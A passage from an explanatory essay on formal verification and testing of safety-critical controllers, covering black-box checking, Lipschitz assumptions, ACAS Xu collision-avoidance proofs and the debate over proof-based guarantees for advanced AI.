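3. If there is one, run its inputs on the real system. If the real system also fails, stop. If it doesn't, the automaton is wrong, so use the run to correct it.
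4. If there is no violation, test whether the automaton and the system ever behave differently. Any difference goes back into the first step.

FalCAuN, an entrant in the transmission competition, works this way. *Efficient Black-Box Checking* identifies the fourth step as the most computationally demanding, and *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) adds robustness scores to guide the search.

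The second step is a proof about the learned automaton. It applies to the system only if the two are equivalent, which finite tests can't establish without further knowledge. Knowing a limit on the number of states the system can have would be enough in principle, but the number of tests may still be impractical. For example, a machine with two buttons might fail only after one particular sequence of 20 presses and start again after any wrong press. It needs only about 20 states, but there are more than a million sequences to try, or about a trillion if the failure takes 40 presses.

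### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

The same difficulty affects every method that uses only runs. Suppose a method finds no failure in a finite number of runs and reports that the system is safe. A second system could behave identically in all those runs but fail on an untested disturbance trajectory. The method would wrongly report that the second system is safe too, even if it chooses each run based on earlier results, because those results would be the same for both systems.

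We can rule out the second system in advance by making an assumption. A common one, called a Lipschitz bound, limits how fast the outcome can change as the disturbances change. In the toy example, the score is 8 minus the final position. Suppose changing any push by 1 changes the score by at most 1. A run with no pushes scores 8. If every push is between −1.5 and 1.5, four pushes can lower the score by at most 6. The score then never falls below 2, so under this assumption a single run proves the system safe.

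A looser limit makes the proof require more computation. The tester can divide the range of each push into equal intervals and run every combination of their midpoints. Each run then covers the small region around its combination.

| Known limit on the change in score per unit of push | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 256 |
| 10 | 614,656 |

The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of steps. The limit can't be derived from the runs, because a sudden jump may lie between any two of them. It has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a ship's maximum turn rate, or from an analysis of its code.

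For collision avoidance, there may be no useful limit on how much a small change in the aircraft's state can change the outcome. A difference of one foot in altitude can switch the advice from "climb" to "descend", which can turn a wide miss into a near collision. Bak and Tran found a collision that seems to have such a cause. Seconds before it, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different numbers as inputs to the network.

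The rounding step addresses this problem by making the controller give the same advice everywhere inside a cell. One run of the network therefore determines the advice for the whole cell, however large or irregular the network is, and the proof doesn't depend on assuming that the controller behaves regularly between tested points. The method still needs equations for the aircraft's motion, and the rounded controller may perform slightly worse than the original. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of inputs, so the method suits a controller with five inputs far better than one that works from camera images.

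The 3/N bound from random testing needs no assumption about how smoothly the system behaves, but it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate and can't rule out failure.

### The dispute over proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. In the ACAS X proofs, the three parts are the equations of flight, the absence of near mid-air collisions, and the theorem prover. The guarantee can be absolute or a limit on the probability of harm.

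Society already holds critical infrastructure and safety-critical systems to high standards. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that standards for AI systems should be at least as strict, because these systems may soon be at least as critical, either through their use in such settings or through greater capability and autonomy. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe. They also argue that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them.

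The first part of this argument seems right to me even if one doubts that the proofs are feasible. For a system that could do great harm, it is reasonable to ask its developer for better evidence than a search that found no failure.

The aircraft cases show why sceptics can object to each of the three parts. The model is the most serious problem. Two aircraft obey simple equations, but the first proofs still had to assume that one flies straight. No comparable equations exist for a hospital, a financial market or a conversation with a person. A model that allows for everything people might do would leave almost nothing provably safe, much as allowing for a pilot who might dive for five seconds increased the safe distance to 36,000 feet. A narrower model would leave out the unexpected behaviour that people most want protection from.

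Safety is easier to specify for aircraft than for most things, because a threshold of "500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically" is hard to dispute. Even so, one of the ten ACAS Xu properties was wrong. It is much harder to state exactly what it means for an AI assistant not to harm its user. Verification would also have to go much further, from proving a property for one image in a network with 138 million parameters to proving a property of everything a much larger model might do.

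A defender can answer that the proof doesn't have to cover the AI system's internals. An untrusted system could propose actions, and a small verified component could reject any that leave a safe region. The safe regions for ACAS X would suit this arrangement, since they apply to any system that issues the same kinds of advice. This is a good answer when the dangerous actions are physical and someone can define the region, but it helps much less when the harm depends on what people do with the system's output. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the world we can model well enough, and less about whether computers can carry out the proofs.

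Reducing the labour of proof would still help. For the longer ACAS X study, Jeannin and colleagues wrote instructions for the prover by hand, and most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables. The theorem-proving category of *ARCH26* tests provers running fully automatically, with hints, and with a complete script to check. AI systems could take over much of this labour by writing the hints and scripts, and nobody would have to trust them, because the prover checks each step. Engineers could then prove more properties and repeat the proofs for each new version. They would still have to judge whether the assumption that an intruder flies straight holds for real aircraft.
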